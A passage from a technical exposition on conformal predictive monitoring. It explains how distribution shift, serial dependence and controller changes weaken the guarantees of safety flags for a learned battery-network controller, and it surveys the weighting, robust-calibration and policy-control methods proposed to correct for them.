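*Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor, GenQPM, that gives each kind of future, or mode, its own robustness interval. GenQPM uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, to generate many possible paths from the current state. A classifier sorts the paths by mode, and the monitor calculates the robustness of each path. For a 90% target, the 5% and 95% quantiles within a mode give a first interval. Calibration then measures how far actual robustness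 values in that mode fall outside such intervals and moves both ends by the amount needed to reach the target. Like separate thresholds for storms, this is calibration by group, but here the group depends on the path the system will take, which is unknown when the monitor makes its prediction.

The model was trained on 3,000 paths per task and calibrated with paths from 600 starting states. The table compares the average width of a single interval for all modes with the total width of the separate intervals, using an exact classifier.

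| Simulated task | One interval | Separate intervals | Coverage in each mode (target 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal that settles at one of three levels | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9% to 90.5% |
| Car at a crossroads, no right turn | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3% to 99.7% |
| Car at a crossroads, distance from another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6% to 93.9% |
| Car at a crossroads, both rules and a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6% to 97.3% |
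| Robot crossing a room with obstacles | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2% to 90.3% |

Separate intervals were about half as wide when the modes had clearly different robustness values, but wider in the distance-keeping task, where every mode was safe. The robot rarely took two of its four routes, and the monitor could not give a finite interval for every state. Cairoli and colleagues write that the intervals always met the target in each mode, but their reported coverage falls as low as 86.2%. With only 200 starting states in each test, chance could explain shortfalls of this size.

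How useful the separate intervals are depends on what determines the mode. At the crossroads, the car can avoid a right turn once the interval for that turn falls below zero. On the battery network, the weather determines whether the cloud arrives, so a cautious monitor has to raise a flag if any mode's interval reaches zero or less. The intervals don't show how likely each mode is. If the classifier learned the modes from data, the guarantee applies to the classifier's categories, which may differ from the true ones.

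### What covering the path implies about misses and false alarms

A run can fail without a flag only if its path leaves the region, so unflagged failures make up at most 5% of all runs. When failures are rare, the flag could miss all of them and still meet this bound. This is a realistic danger when failures have unusual causes. For example, if a capacitor bank sticks in the on position, the voltage may rise well above the forecast of a model trained without examples of this fault, so the forecast error is largest on the day of the failure.

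Even with this guarantee, an unflagged run can be less than 95% likely to be safe. If the flag goes up on 900 of 1,000 days, the bound still allows 50 failures among the 100 unflagged days, so half of those days could fail. In general, the share of unflagged runs that fail is at most α divided by the share of runs that go unflagged. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their probabilities are unconditional, but they still describe an unflagged run as meeting its requirement with probability at least 95%, which is easy to misread as a guarantee about that particular run.

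The method does not limit how often false alarms occur. If the voltage peaks at about 1.04 on most good days and the margin is 0.018, the flag will go up on most of those days even if the forecasts are excellent. Lowering the margin to 0.008 would remove many of those flags, but that requires a more accurate model, a shorter forecast or a higher tolerated error.

An engineer with recorded failures can bound the rate of missed failures by using the forecast peak voltage as the score and calibrating it on those recordings, as with the spread among the five networks. The flag then no longer depends on a region that covers the path, and the guarantee still holds if the forecast is consistently too low.

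### The flight-test monitor

Feldman and colleagues' alarm for test pilots calibrates forecasts on failures in this way. During the rudder manoeuvre, a linear model takes the last three readings of six quantities, including the roll rate and sideways acceleration, and predicts all six a quarter of a second ahead. The alarm compares this prediction with predictions from simulated safe and unsafe flights, using the same nearest-neighbour rule as the drone alarm. The pilot sees a p-value that rises with the danger, and aborts the manoeuvre when the p-value reaches the target miss rate.

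They calibrated the alarm ten times, each time with 50 unsafe simulated flights, and tested each version on 500 more. The average miss rate stayed below every target they tried. The alarm also raised fewer false alarms than versions without the forecast, including one that compared the 18 recent readings directly and one that first compressed them to six numbers.

The only alternative that did as well or better was a simpler alarm that skipped the comparison with past flights and used the predicted sideways acceleration as the score. Using the current acceleration gave worse results, so much of the benefit came from predicting the acceleration. The simpler alarm's average miss rate was slightly above the target in places, which Feldman and colleagues attribute to the small number of repetitions. This is plausible because, at a 5% target, the average of ten such calibrations has a standard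 deviation of nearly one percentage point.

They keep the nearest-neighbour rule for cases where nobody can write the safety limit as a formula, or where checking it takes too long during a flight. The battery network has an explicit voltage limit, so its engineer could start with the forecast peak voltage as the score.

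## How infrastructure breaks the exchangeability assumption, and what that costs

Every threshold described so far is set from past runs and depends on the next run being exchangeable with them. On a power network it seldom is, because seasons change, customers buy electric cars, cables corrode and engineers retrain the controller. The effect on a flag depends on both the kind and the size of the change.

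### Three kinds of change

Serial dependence means that neighbouring days resemble each other, even if every day follows the same distribution and the network doesn't change in the long run. A hot Tuesday often follows a hot Monday, so the order of the days carries information and they aren't exchangeable.

With changed inputs, some conditions become more or less common, but any given conditions still produce the same scores and the same failures as before. Take the earlier flag that missed 1% of ordinary failures and 41% of storm failures, for an average of 5% when storms caused a tenth of the failures. If storms come to cause 30% of them, the average miss rate becomes

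0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 41% = 13%.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. An engineer can often see it in load and weather records before anything fails. If its size is known, reweighting the calibration cases can restore the guarantee, as Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues show in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*.

The third kind, a changed relation between score and failure, does the most damage to a flag. Suppose a change on the network makes the five neural networks agree as closely on failing days as on good ones. A flag with a 5% false-alarm rate is then no better than the random score described earlier, and misses 95% of failures. The false-alarm rate stays the same, and the number of flags hardly changes because failures are rare, so the engineer can discover the problem only from the outcomes of runs. That takes years at one failure in 1,000 days. Reweighting can't help when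 no calibration case shows the new relation.

### What changes on a network

Load changes with the seasons and weather, so a threshold calibrated on 90 good days between January and March has never been tested on an air-conditioning load. Calibrating on a full year helps, but the false-alarm rate is then limited only on average over the year, so false alarms can still cluster in summer.

Demand growth from new housing and vehicle chargers raises loads year after year, while a fixed threshold still reflects the older, lower loads. If good-day scores follow a normal distribution, a false-alarm rate of 5% becomes about 13% when their mean rises by half a standard deviation, and about 26% when it rises by a full one. The same growth could lower the miss rate if it also raised the scores of failing days.

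*Ageing equipment.* *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* lists degrading transformer insulation, corroding conductors and rising cable impedance among the changes that can mislead a learned controller. Each change is small and, according to the paper, often indistinguishable from random noise, but the changes accumulate. Suppose the voltage drops by 0.04 per unit along a feeder at the evening peak, from 1.00 to 0.96. If corroded connectors raise the feeder's impedance by 30%, the same current causes a drop of 0.052, and the voltage falls to 0.948, below a lower limit of 0.95. The five neural networks were trained with the old impedance, so they may still all predict that the settings are fine. The relation between load and voltage has changed, which can happen without any change in the weather or the load itself.

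During maintenance, an operator may change the network's topology by opening one switch, closing another and feeding part of the network from a different substation. The same battery settings then immediately have a different effect on voltage. The operator knows when this happens, so each configuration could have its own threshold. But a configuration in use three days a year would take more than six years to supply 19 calibration days, even if the controller succeeded on all of them.

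A constant sensor error does not break exchangeability, but replacing the sensor does, because measurements on all later days then have a different error from those on the calibration days. If the new sensor reads 0.005 per unit too low, a true voltage of 1.052 appears as 1.047. The controller does not act, and the log wrongly records the day as a success even though the voltage was over the limit of 1.05.

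*Retrained controllers.* If the engineer retrains the five neural networks along with the controller, their spread may be on a different scale, which would make the old threshold of 0.5 meaningless. Keeping the old networks doesn't solve the problem, because they are now applied to actions that the old controller would not have taken. Retraining also removes the failures that the engineer knew about, and the remaining ones may have lower scores than those in the calibration set.

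### Shift caused by the controller itself

A controller also affects which states it encounters. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) study this in *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming*, using the case of a car driving among pedestrians. The car predicts a pedestrian's path with a neural network trained on recorded encounters, and plans its speed accordingly. But pedestrians slow down or change direction when a car approaches, so a car that drives differently from the one in the recordings encounters different pedestrian behaviour.

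The error bound on the predictions affects the car's plan, the plan affects the pedestrian, and the pedestrian's new behaviour can invalidate the error bound. Wang and colleagues call this circular problem a "logical deadlock".

The new driving policy changes how often each situation arises, but they assume that the prediction errors in any one situation follow the same distribution as before. Setting a separate bound for each region of situations is not enough, because the mix of situations within a region may also change. They therefore also assume that the error distribution changes only gradually between similar situations.

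On the battery network, the charge at 6 p.m. depends on what the controller did during the afternoon. A new controller that discharges the batteries earlier could leave them with less charge at the evening peak than on any calibration day, even in the same weather. This would still be a case of changed inputs if the score and the chance of failure depended only on measured quantities such as load, sunshine and charge.

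They may also depend on something nobody measures. Suppose some households have batteries that react to the local voltage and don't report their charge. A controller that holds the voltage lower in the afternoon may leave those batteries empty by the evening. The controller's readings would then match those from a calibration day, but the voltage would respond differently, so replacing the controller would have changed the relation between score and failure.

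### A bound on the loss

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage such changes can cost. It uses the total-variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions P and Q give to the same event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same values. If scores exceed 0.4 on 5% of days under one distribution and on 12% under another, the distance is at least 0.07.

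Now take the sequence of n calibration scores followed by the new day's score, and swap the new score with the i-th calibration score. Let dᵢ be the total-variation distance between the distributions of the original and swapped sequences. If the days are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero. In general, with a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 on each calibration day, fixed in advance,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

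The ordinary threshold gives every day a weight of 1, so the loss is at most the sum of the distances divided by n + 1.

The proof for equal weights adapts the rank argument. A false alarm requires the new score to be among the highest α(n + 1) of all n + 1 scores. Under exchangeability, every score is equally likely to be in that group. Without exchangeability, the new score's probability of being in the group exceeds that of the i-th calibration score by at most dᵢ. The average probability over all n + 1 scores is at most α, because the group contains at most that share of the scores. Averaging the n + 1 inequalities gives the bound.

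Suppose there are 100 equally weighted calibration days and the swap distance grows by 0.001 for each day of age. The newest day then has a distance of 0.001 and the oldest 0.100. The 100 distances add up to 5.05, and 5.05/101 is 0.05, so a 95% guarantee becomes a 90% guarantee and the permitted false-alarm rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

Barber and colleagues show that, for independent days, the swap distance is at most twice the distance between the two days' distributions. Growth of 0.001 a day in the swap distance therefore covers slow drift, in which the probability of any event on the network changes by no more than five percentage points in 100 days.

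| Calibration days | When the threshold is used | Largest possible loss | Coverage still guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | the next day | 0.95 points | 94.05% |
| 100 | the next day | 5 points | 90% |
| 365 | the next day | 18.25 points | 76.75% |
| 100 | 100 days later than that | 14.9 points | 80.1% |

A longer record makes the threshold more reliable if the data are exchangeable, but if they drift, it also brings in older days. If the threshold is fixed, all its calibration days also keep getting older while it is in use.

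Barber and colleagues also point out that the loss is added to the error rate. A loss of five percentage points raises a 5% error rate to 10% and a 0.1% error rate to 5.1%, which is 51 times what the operator asked for. A small amount of drift therefore causes the largest relative increase in errors for flags with very strict targets.

*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) applies the theorem to alarms and limits the false-alarm rate in both directions. The rate can exceed its target by at most the weighted distance, or fall below it by at most that distance plus a small term that depends on the sample size. In the 100-day example, this allows any rate from zero to 10%. A rate near zero can mean that scores on good days have fallen and the threshold is now too high to catch a modest rise.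 Without further assumptions, nobody can tell in advance which way the rate will move.

### Why the distances are rarely known

To calculate the bound, an engineer would need to know how tomorrow's distribution differs from that of each past day. They can't measure this, because each day happens only once and tomorrow hasn't happened yet.

Comparing whole periods is easier but still takes a lot of data. Suppose good-day scores follow a normal distribution and a new switch raises their mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. The total-variation distance is then about 0.04. An engineer would need about 800 good days before the switch and 800 after it for the difference in means to be twice its standard error. That is more than four years of operation, during which other things would have changed.

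Even with the right distances, the bound can be far larger than the actual loss, because it covers the worst change of a given size. If all 100 calibration days came before the switch, the bound would allow a loss of up to 7.7 percentage points. The actual loss would be about 1.1 points, since the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 6.1%.

The theorem bounds the lost coverage using the distances between scores, which can be much smaller than the distances between the raw data. New rooftop panels might change every solar reading on the network but not the spread among the five neural networks. The theorem also doesn't require the whole record to be close to exchangeable. Barber and colleagues give an example in which a yes/no outcome has a probability slightly above one half on even days and slightly below it on odd days. A long record would show the alternation clearly, but swapping two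 days is nearly undetectable. If the probabilities are 50.5% and 49.5%, conformal prediction loses at most two percentage points of coverage.

Barber and colleagues say that the guarantee is meaningless when the distances are large, and that no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions if the new case is nothing like the old ones. They leave open whether the data could show that the loss of coverage is likely to be large. For an operator, the bound is therefore mainly a reason to prefer recent calibration days and replace old thresholds, since it seldom gives an error rate usable in a safety case.

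### What serial dependence costs

Serial dependence alone weakens the guarantee much less. In *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data*, Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2024) prove that the ordinary split method keeps its guarantee, less a penalty, when the process is stationary (its probabilities don't change over time) and its dependence on the past fades. They measure this dependence by a coefficient β(a), the total-variation distance between the joint distribution of the past and the future starting a steps later, and the joint distribution if the two were independent. Their proof divides the record into blocks, and blocks separated by a long enough gap are almost independent. The engineer calculates the threshold in the usual way, without choosing any blocks.

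They tested this on simulated series in which each value is λ times the previous value plus random noise. With 500 calibration cases and a 90% target, coverage stayed above 89% for λ up to 0.99 and fell significantly only at 0.999 and above. At λ = 0.99, the effect of a disturbance halves in about 69 steps. At 0.999, halving takes about 693 steps, more than the 500 in the calibration record.

This result may not carry over to a flag. The models in the experiment predicted each value from the previous 11, which removes much of the dependence between prediction errors, so the errors can be close to independent even if the series changes slowly. The spread among the battery network's five neural networks isn't corrected this way and could stay high throughout a hot spell. If scores one day apart had a correlation of 0.8, and the correlation shrank by the same factor with each additional day,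 90 days of scores would determine the average only about as well as 10 independent days. The loss of precision would be smaller for a high quantile, but a threshold set from one spring's data could still be far from the right value.

The proven penalty is also much larger than the losses in the simulations. For scores that depend only on the current case, *Predictive inference for time series* (Barber and Pananjady, 2025) summarises the penalty as being of the order of √(τ/n) plus β(τ) and two similar terms, ignoring logarithmic factors, where τ is a gap long enough for dependence to fade. With 500 cases and a gap of five steps, √(5/500) is 10 percentage points, twice the error allowance of a 5% flag. More data reduces the penalty, as long as the process stays stationary while the engineer collects the data.

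On financial data, Oliveira and colleagues found that coverage fell slightly below its target on average, and further below in turbulent periods. They predicted oil prices minute by minute with a 90% coverage target and recalculated the threshold from a moving window. With 500 calibration cases, coverage was 89.4% in calm periods and 87.1% in volatile ones. With 5,000 cases, coverage rose to 90.0% and 89.3%. Their theorem for non-stationary data adds a second penalty for drift, which more data doesn't reduce. This penalty equals the total-variation distance between the new case and a randomly chosen calibration case.

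### Measured losses

Barber and colleagues measured the effect on two and a half years of electricity records from New South Wales and Victoria, collected between 1996 and 1999. They used a linear model to predict the electricity transferred between the two states from the price and demand in each. To remove most of the daily cycle, they used only the readings from 9 a.m. to noon, which left 3,444 time points. The prediction intervals were meant to cover 90% of the actual values but covered 85.2%, so the error rate was 14.8% instead of 10%.

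Repeating the experiment with the same records in random order gave 89.9% coverage. Only the order had changed, so it accounted for the 4.7-point difference. An engineer could make the same comparison with a year of flag scores before relying on a threshold.

Most of the loss in coverage came during a long stretch near the middle of the record, when transfers between the states were more erratic than before. Coverage later recovered, so an operator who looked only at the final average would have underestimated how unreliable the intervals were during that stretch.

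In this experiment, the researchers refitted the model and recalculated the intervals at every step, using all the earlier data, and coverage still fell. A threshold set once at the beginning could not have adjusted to the erratic period, although it also would not have included outdated cases from that period afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that drift in electricity data can substantially reduce coverage, but it does not show how quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date.

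In simulations with the same method and target, average coverage was 83.5% when the relation between inputs and outcome changed abruptly twice in 2,000 steps, and 83.8% when it changed gradually. Coverage dropped steeply after the abrupt changes, which resemble a new network topology. Under gradual change, which is more like ageing cables, coverage declined slowly, and this would be harder to notice.

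Their largest loss of coverage came with a fixed calibration set, in an experiment on election data. They calibrated on 1,119 US counties in the Eastern time zone and predicted the change in the Democratic vote between 2016 and 2020 in 1,957 other counties. Coverage was 74.3%, below the 90% target. A utility that calibrates a flag at some of its sites and installs it at others takes a similar risk, even if no time passes between the two steps.

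### Many sites missing at once

Misses can cluster across sites, as they can across the days of one storm, even with a 5% limit at each site. Suppose a company runs the learned controller on 100 separate networks, and a heatwave makes it fail on all of them. The table compares independent misses, fully shared misses and an intermediate case. In the intermediate case, one heatwave in ten is of an unfamiliar kind. Each flag has a 41% chance of missing the failure in an unfamiliar heatwave and a 1% chance in any other.

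| | Independent | Partly shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate at each site | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Expected number of misses | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that no site misses | 0.6% | 33% | 95% |
| Chance of 10 or more misses | 2.8% | 10% | 5% |
| Chance of 20 or more misses | about 1 in 10 million | 10% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 miss | practically zero | practically zero | 5% |

The conformal guarantee is the same in all three columns. If misses are independent, the company can expect a few unflagged failures in nearly every heatwave and could keep enough repair crews for them. If misses are fully shared, it would usually have no unflagged failures but occasionally have 100, which could be far more than its crews can handle.

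Weather is only one source of shared misses. If all the sites run the same controller and the same five neural networks, they miss the same kinds of failure, and a faulty software update reaches them all at once. False alarms can also coincide. A 5% false-alarm rate across 100 successful sites averages five flags a day, but that average could come from 100 flags on one day in twenty and none on the others. This matters a great deal if the fallback is a small team of human operators.

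The climate experiment by Oliveira and colleagues suggests how strong such sharing can be. They predicted 14-day average temperatures at 7,512 locations around the globe from the averages for the same date over the previous 30 years. On any given date, all locations used the same error margin, calculated from earlier years. Average coverage was 90.9% against a 90% target, but its standard deviation over time was 3.3 percentage points. If the errors at different locations had been independent, the standard deviation would have been only about 0.3 percentage points. About 76 independent locations would produce a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points, although gradual changes in the climate could account for some of the observed variation.

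Coverage varied even more from place to place, with a standard deviation of 13 points. A single threshold for a whole fleet could therefore leave some sites with much higher miss rates than others, even if the fleet's average was on target.

To limit joint misses, the company could treat each heatwave as one calibration case, scored by the lowest score among the sites that failed in it. With 19 past heatwaves and the lowest of these scores as the threshold, the chance of missing even one failing site in the next heatwave is at most 5%, if the heatwaves are exchangeable. This threshold would be lower than one calibrated site by site, so it would cause more false alarms. The 100 sites would not enlarge the calibration set, so the company would still have to record or simulate 19 separate heatwaves.

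## Correcting the threshold for a shift that is known or bounded

An engineer who expects more heatwaves next summer can correct the flag's threshold in advance. If the engineer knows how the mix of days will change, weighting the calibration scores to match the new mix restores the guarantee. If the engineer knows only that the change will be small, they can set a more cautious threshold that covers the worst change of that size. Replacing the controller also causes a shift, but in that case the engineer knows both controllers.

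### Weighting the calibration days

Tibshirani and colleagues give each calibration day a weight w, which is the probability of its conditions in deployment divided by their probability in the calibration data. The new day also gets a weight, and because its score is still unknown, the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest calibration score t for which

(weight of calibration days scoring t or less) / (weight of all calibration days + weight of the new day) ≥ 1 − α.

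If every weight is 1, the denominator is n + 1 and this is the ordinary rule. Only the ratios between weights matter, since a common factor cancels.

Suppose that 20 of 100 successful calibration days were heatwave days, and forecasters expect heatwaves on half of the days next summer. Heatwave days become 2.5 times as likely and other days 0.625 times as likely, so a heatwave day should count four times as much as any other day. With weights of 4 and 1, the calibration days have a total weight of 160. A new heatwave day brings the total to 164, and 5% of that is 8.2. The new day uses 4 of that 8.2, so only one calibration heatwave day can score above the threshold. If the five highest calibration scores all came from heatwave days, the threshold rises from the fifth-highest score to the second-highest.

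The price is a less reliable threshold, because it now depends heavily on 20 of the days. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 160² / (20 × 4² + 80 × 1²) = 64.

The guarantee still holds on average over calibration sets, but the false-alarm rate varies between them about as much as with 64 equally weighted days. Its standard deviation is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for 100 equally weighted days. If heatwave days had a weight of 20, the effective sample size would be 29 instead of 64.

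The same weights work for a flag calibrated on recorded failures, provided that the chance of failure in any given conditions stays the same. An engineer can therefore collect failures faster in a simulator by simulating heavy-load days five times as often as they really occur, then restore the right mix by giving each failure from those days a fifth of the usual weight. The engineer knows these weights exactly, having chosen how often to simulate each kind of day.

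Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of airfoil noise, using a linear model to predict the sound level from five variables, including air speed and angle. They created a shift by resampling the test data to favour some values of two of these variables. With a 90% target, average coverage over 5,000 random splits was 90.2% without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting raised it to 90.8%, although coverage varied more from split to split, as expected with a smaller effective sample size. These weights were exact because the researchers had created the shift themselves.

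### What weighting assumes

Weighting corrects only for shifts in the inputs, where the same conditions still lead to the same scores and outcomes. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) repeats Michael Jordan's argument that such shifts are no more plausible in practice than others, especially when an unmeasured variable affects the outcome. On the battery network, one such variable is the charge of household batteries that don't report it.

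The weights must also be accurate. Tibshirani and colleagues say that an engineer can estimate them from a large number of deployment cases without recorded outcomes, so weather and load records would be enough, even on a network that almost never fails. But Barber and colleagues note that correct coverage requires the ratio to be known exactly or approximated well, and Cauchois and colleagues call this challenging when there are many input quantities. For example, a threshold that flags 1% of good ordinary days and 9% of good heatwave days flags the intended 5% on average if half of the days are heatwave days, but 6.3% if the forecasters were wrong and the share is two-thirds.

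Finally, every condition that can occur in deployment must have been possible in calibration. As a condition becomes rarer in the calibration data, its weight grows. In the heatwave example, a new day with a weight above 8.4 would use up the whole 5% allowance by itself, making its threshold infinite. As with too few calibration cases, a flag that limits false alarms would then never be raised, and one that limits misses would always be raised. The second is much more sensible on an unfamiliar day. An engineer who left out the new day's weight would see no sign of the problem, because the threshold would look ordinary for either kind of flag.

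If a condition has zero probability in calibration, such as the first day above 40°C, the weight is undefined and the theorem doesn't apply. If 3% of deployment days were like this and the flag went up on every good one, a 5% false-alarm rate on the remaining days would become 7.9% overall. The simplest policy is to use the optimiser on such days, whatever the flag shows.

Setting a separate threshold for each group is sometimes better than weighting. The 20 heatwave days are just enough to set their own threshold at the 5% level, and separate thresholds for heatwaves and other days remain valid for any mix of the two, so nobody has to forecast how common heatwaves will be. Weighting is more useful when conditions vary continuously or when a group has too few cases for its own threshold.

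### Covering every shift up to a stated size

Cauchois and colleagues assume that the new distribution of scores lies within a stated distance of the old one, so the engineer doesn't need to know how the scores will change. Their method finds the highest threshold that any distribution within that distance would need. Their main result is that, for the distances they study, this threshold is an ordinary quantile of the old scores at a stricter level, which makes it easy to calculate. The level depends on the target and on the kind and size of the distance, but not on the scores.

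If the total-variation distance from the previous section is at most ε, the engineer corrects for the shift by subtracting ε from the target false-alarm rate. An event with probability b in calibration has probability at least b − ε in deployment. For a distance of 0.03 and a target of at most 5%, the engineer calibrates at 2%, so the probability of no false alarm is at least 98% in calibration and at least 95% in deployment.

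| Total-variation distance allowed | Calibrate at | Fewest calibration cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 24 |
| 0.03 | 2% | 49 |
| 0.04 | 1% | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0% | no finite threshold |

At a distance of 0.05, 5% of good days could have scores higher than any yet recorded, so no finite threshold can guarantee the target, however much data is collected.

*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* and *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) apply this correction to monitors that forecast whether a system will meet a temporal-logic requirement. Both bound the shift in the system's whole path, and the same bound holds for the forecast error because the monitor calculates the error from the path. An engineer could therefore bound the shift without looking at the scores,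 although that bound may be far too cautious if most of the change in the paths doesn't affect the error.

Whether a usable threshold exists can depend on how the engineer measures distance. Suppose that good-day scores are normally distributed and demand growth raises their mean by a fifth of a standard deviation. Without a correction, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to 7.4%. The total-variation distance is about 0.08, so that measure leaves no finite threshold. The chi-squared distance ρ instead averages the squared relative change in the probability of each score (halved, in the convention used here). An event with probability b in calibration then has probability at least

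b − √(2ρb(1 − b)).

In this example ρ is about 0.02, so it is enough to calibrate at about 2.1%, with a small extra allowance for the sample size. The actual false-alarm rate after the shift would be about 3.3%. The threshold stays finite because the chi-squared distance is infinite for any distribution that includes scores impossible in calibration. A bound on this distance therefore excludes entirely new conditions, which may be the ones an operator fears most.

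Neither measure suits a new sensor that adds a small error to every reading, because the total-variation distance can be close to 1 even though nothing important has changed. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) instead allows a share ρ of cases to change in any way and the rest to move by at most ε. In *When Environments Shift* (2026), which uses this method for safe planning, the engineer tightens the calibration level by ρ, then raises the threshold by the largest change in score that a movement of size ε could cause.

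If a new voltage sensor can change forecast errors by up to 0.002 per unit, and the engineer allows for arbitrary changes on another 1% of days, a 5% flag needs to be calibrated at 4%, with an extra 0.002 added to the margin. Calibrating at 4% takes 24 calibration days. The 0.002 could come from the sensor's data sheet, but the engineer has to judge the 1%.

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) objects that the method of Cauchois and colleagues guards against the worst joint change in conditions and outcomes, without distinguishing a change in the conditions from a change in the outcomes they lead to. The paper's own method handles the two separately to avoid unnecessary caution. On the battery network, an engineer could weight the calibration days for the expected weather and keep the worst-case allowance for ageing equipment, which is harder to measure.

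The stated distance remains the weak point of all these methods. Cauchois and colleagues propose a way to estimate a plausible distance from data, but describe it as heuristic. A 5% flag needs 49 calibration days if the total-variation distance is 0.03 and is impossible if it is 0.05, so an operator who can't tell which distance applies doesn't know whether the flag is possible.

For their self-driving car, Wang and colleagues assume that prediction errors change only gradually between similar situations, and use this to bound the distance. If the error distribution changes by at most L for each unit of difference between situations, the distance within a region of situations is at most L times the region's width. The correction works only if this bound is smaller than the target error. Smaller regions need a smaller correction but more data in total. Suppose the regions depend on load, sunshine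 and battery charge, and each has a distance of 0.03. Halving all three widths reduces the distance to 0.015 and the minimum number of cases per region from 49 to 28, but it replaces each region with eight, which need 224 cases in total. Wang and colleagues report success rates above 99.5% in a driving simulator with several pedestrians, but an engineer would still have to find a value of L for the network.

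### Data that the controller helped to choose

A controller that learns from its own record creates a more complicated shift. Each new version depends on the earlier data, so the order of the cases carries information. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that conformal prediction can handle this in principle. Each case's weight is the probability that it came last, given the n + 1 cases but not their order. This is the total probability of all orderings that put that case last, divided by the total probability of all orderings. If the data are exchangeable, every ordering is equally likely and each weight is 1/(n + 1), as in the ordinary rule.

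This general version is impractical because it requires the joint probability of every ordering, and 19 calibration cases plus one new case have about 2.4 billion billion orderings. The calculation becomes manageable under *feedback covariate shift*, where past data influence which conditions arise next, but the same conditions still lead to the same distribution of outcomes. The unknown part of the probability then cancels, leaving only the rule that selected each case, which the designers know if a learning system made the selection. In simulated protein design and in active learning, where a model picks its own training examples, the method kept its coverage when leading alternatives did not.

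These weights describe the uncertainty for a controller that has already been chosen. Choosing the controller by its estimated risk adds a bias, since chance may have made the safest-looking candidate's estimate too low.

### Limiting how far a new controller may depart from a safe one

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, turn the problem round and restrict the new controller until the old data can vouch for it. The method needs a reference controller whose risk is already acceptable, and both controllers must choose their actions at random with known probabilities. If the safe controller chooses action a in situation x with probability π₀(a | x) and the new one with probability π(a | x), the restricted controller uses probabilities proportional to

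min(π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x)).

Suppose the safe controller picks three battery settings with probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and the new one picks them with probabilities of 10%, 40% and 50%. With β = 2, the restricted probabilities are about 19%, 77% and 4%. The new controller would use the third setting half the time, but the safe controller's record contains very little evidence about that setting, so the cap nearly removes it. A very small β reproduces the safe controller, and a very large one leaves the new controller unchanged.

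To choose β, the method starts near the safe end and raises the cap step by step. At each step, it weights the safe controller's recorded losses to estimate the restricted controller's risk, and adds one imaginary new case with the worst possible loss. It stops before the estimate exceeds the limit α. It starts from the safe end because risk may rise and fall as the cap loosens, and a search from the other end could stop at a cap that only looks safe. If a loss of 1 stands for a day that fails without a flag, α limits unflagged failures as a share of all days.

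Because of the imaginary case, a larger shift requires more data. If that case can weigh up to four times as much as the average recorded day, a 5% limit requires at least 76 recorded days, even if none of them had a loss. With equal weights, 19 days would be enough.

The guarantee on the average loss is

α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced by another. With losses of 0 or 1, a 5% limit and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. It also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so Prinster and colleagues use approximations in practice.

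In active-learning tests on three datasets, the method kept constraint violations at the 20% limit while the model's prediction errors fell, in some cases below those without the limit. In another test, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the constraints. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer trials. The experiments support the mechanism, but their limits are much looser than an operator would accept for voltage failures.

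The method would be hard to use on the battery network. An optimiser that always gives the same answer in the same situation can't serve as the safe reference, since it gives every other setting a probability of zero. The guarantee also requires the mix of situations to stay the same, but a controller's afternoon actions determine the battery charge in the evening. Treating a whole day as one action avoids this problem, but the ratio for a day is the product of 96 ratios. If the new controller were 10% more likely than the old one to make each choice, the ratio for the day would be about 9,400, and a few days would dominate the estimate.

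*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep each newly selected controller within its risk limit with high probability, rather than only on average. Checking candidates one at a time isn't enough because, as with repeated checks of a score, the chance of at least one error grows with the number of candidates. The method therefore estimates the largest amount by which any candidate's risk is underestimated and adds that amount to every candidate's estimated risk. It deploys a candidate only if the corrected risk is within the limit, and otherwise uses a known safe controller. It also replaces the sum over all orderings with a faster approximation.

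The experiments covered breast cancer diagnosis, stock selection and a language model that could decline to answer safety questions. The diagnosis task limited missed cancers to 4%, started with 50 samples and added 20 in each round. Over 500 runs, the version that controls the average stayed below the limit from the start, while competing methods needed more data to reach it. The high-confidence version had the lowest risk in all three tasks. But its guarantee is proven only as the number of rounds grows without limit, so it may not hold for the first few versions of a grid controller. The language-model test also used a fixed sequence of models, so it did not involve feedback from the data.

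### Updating the controller and its margin together

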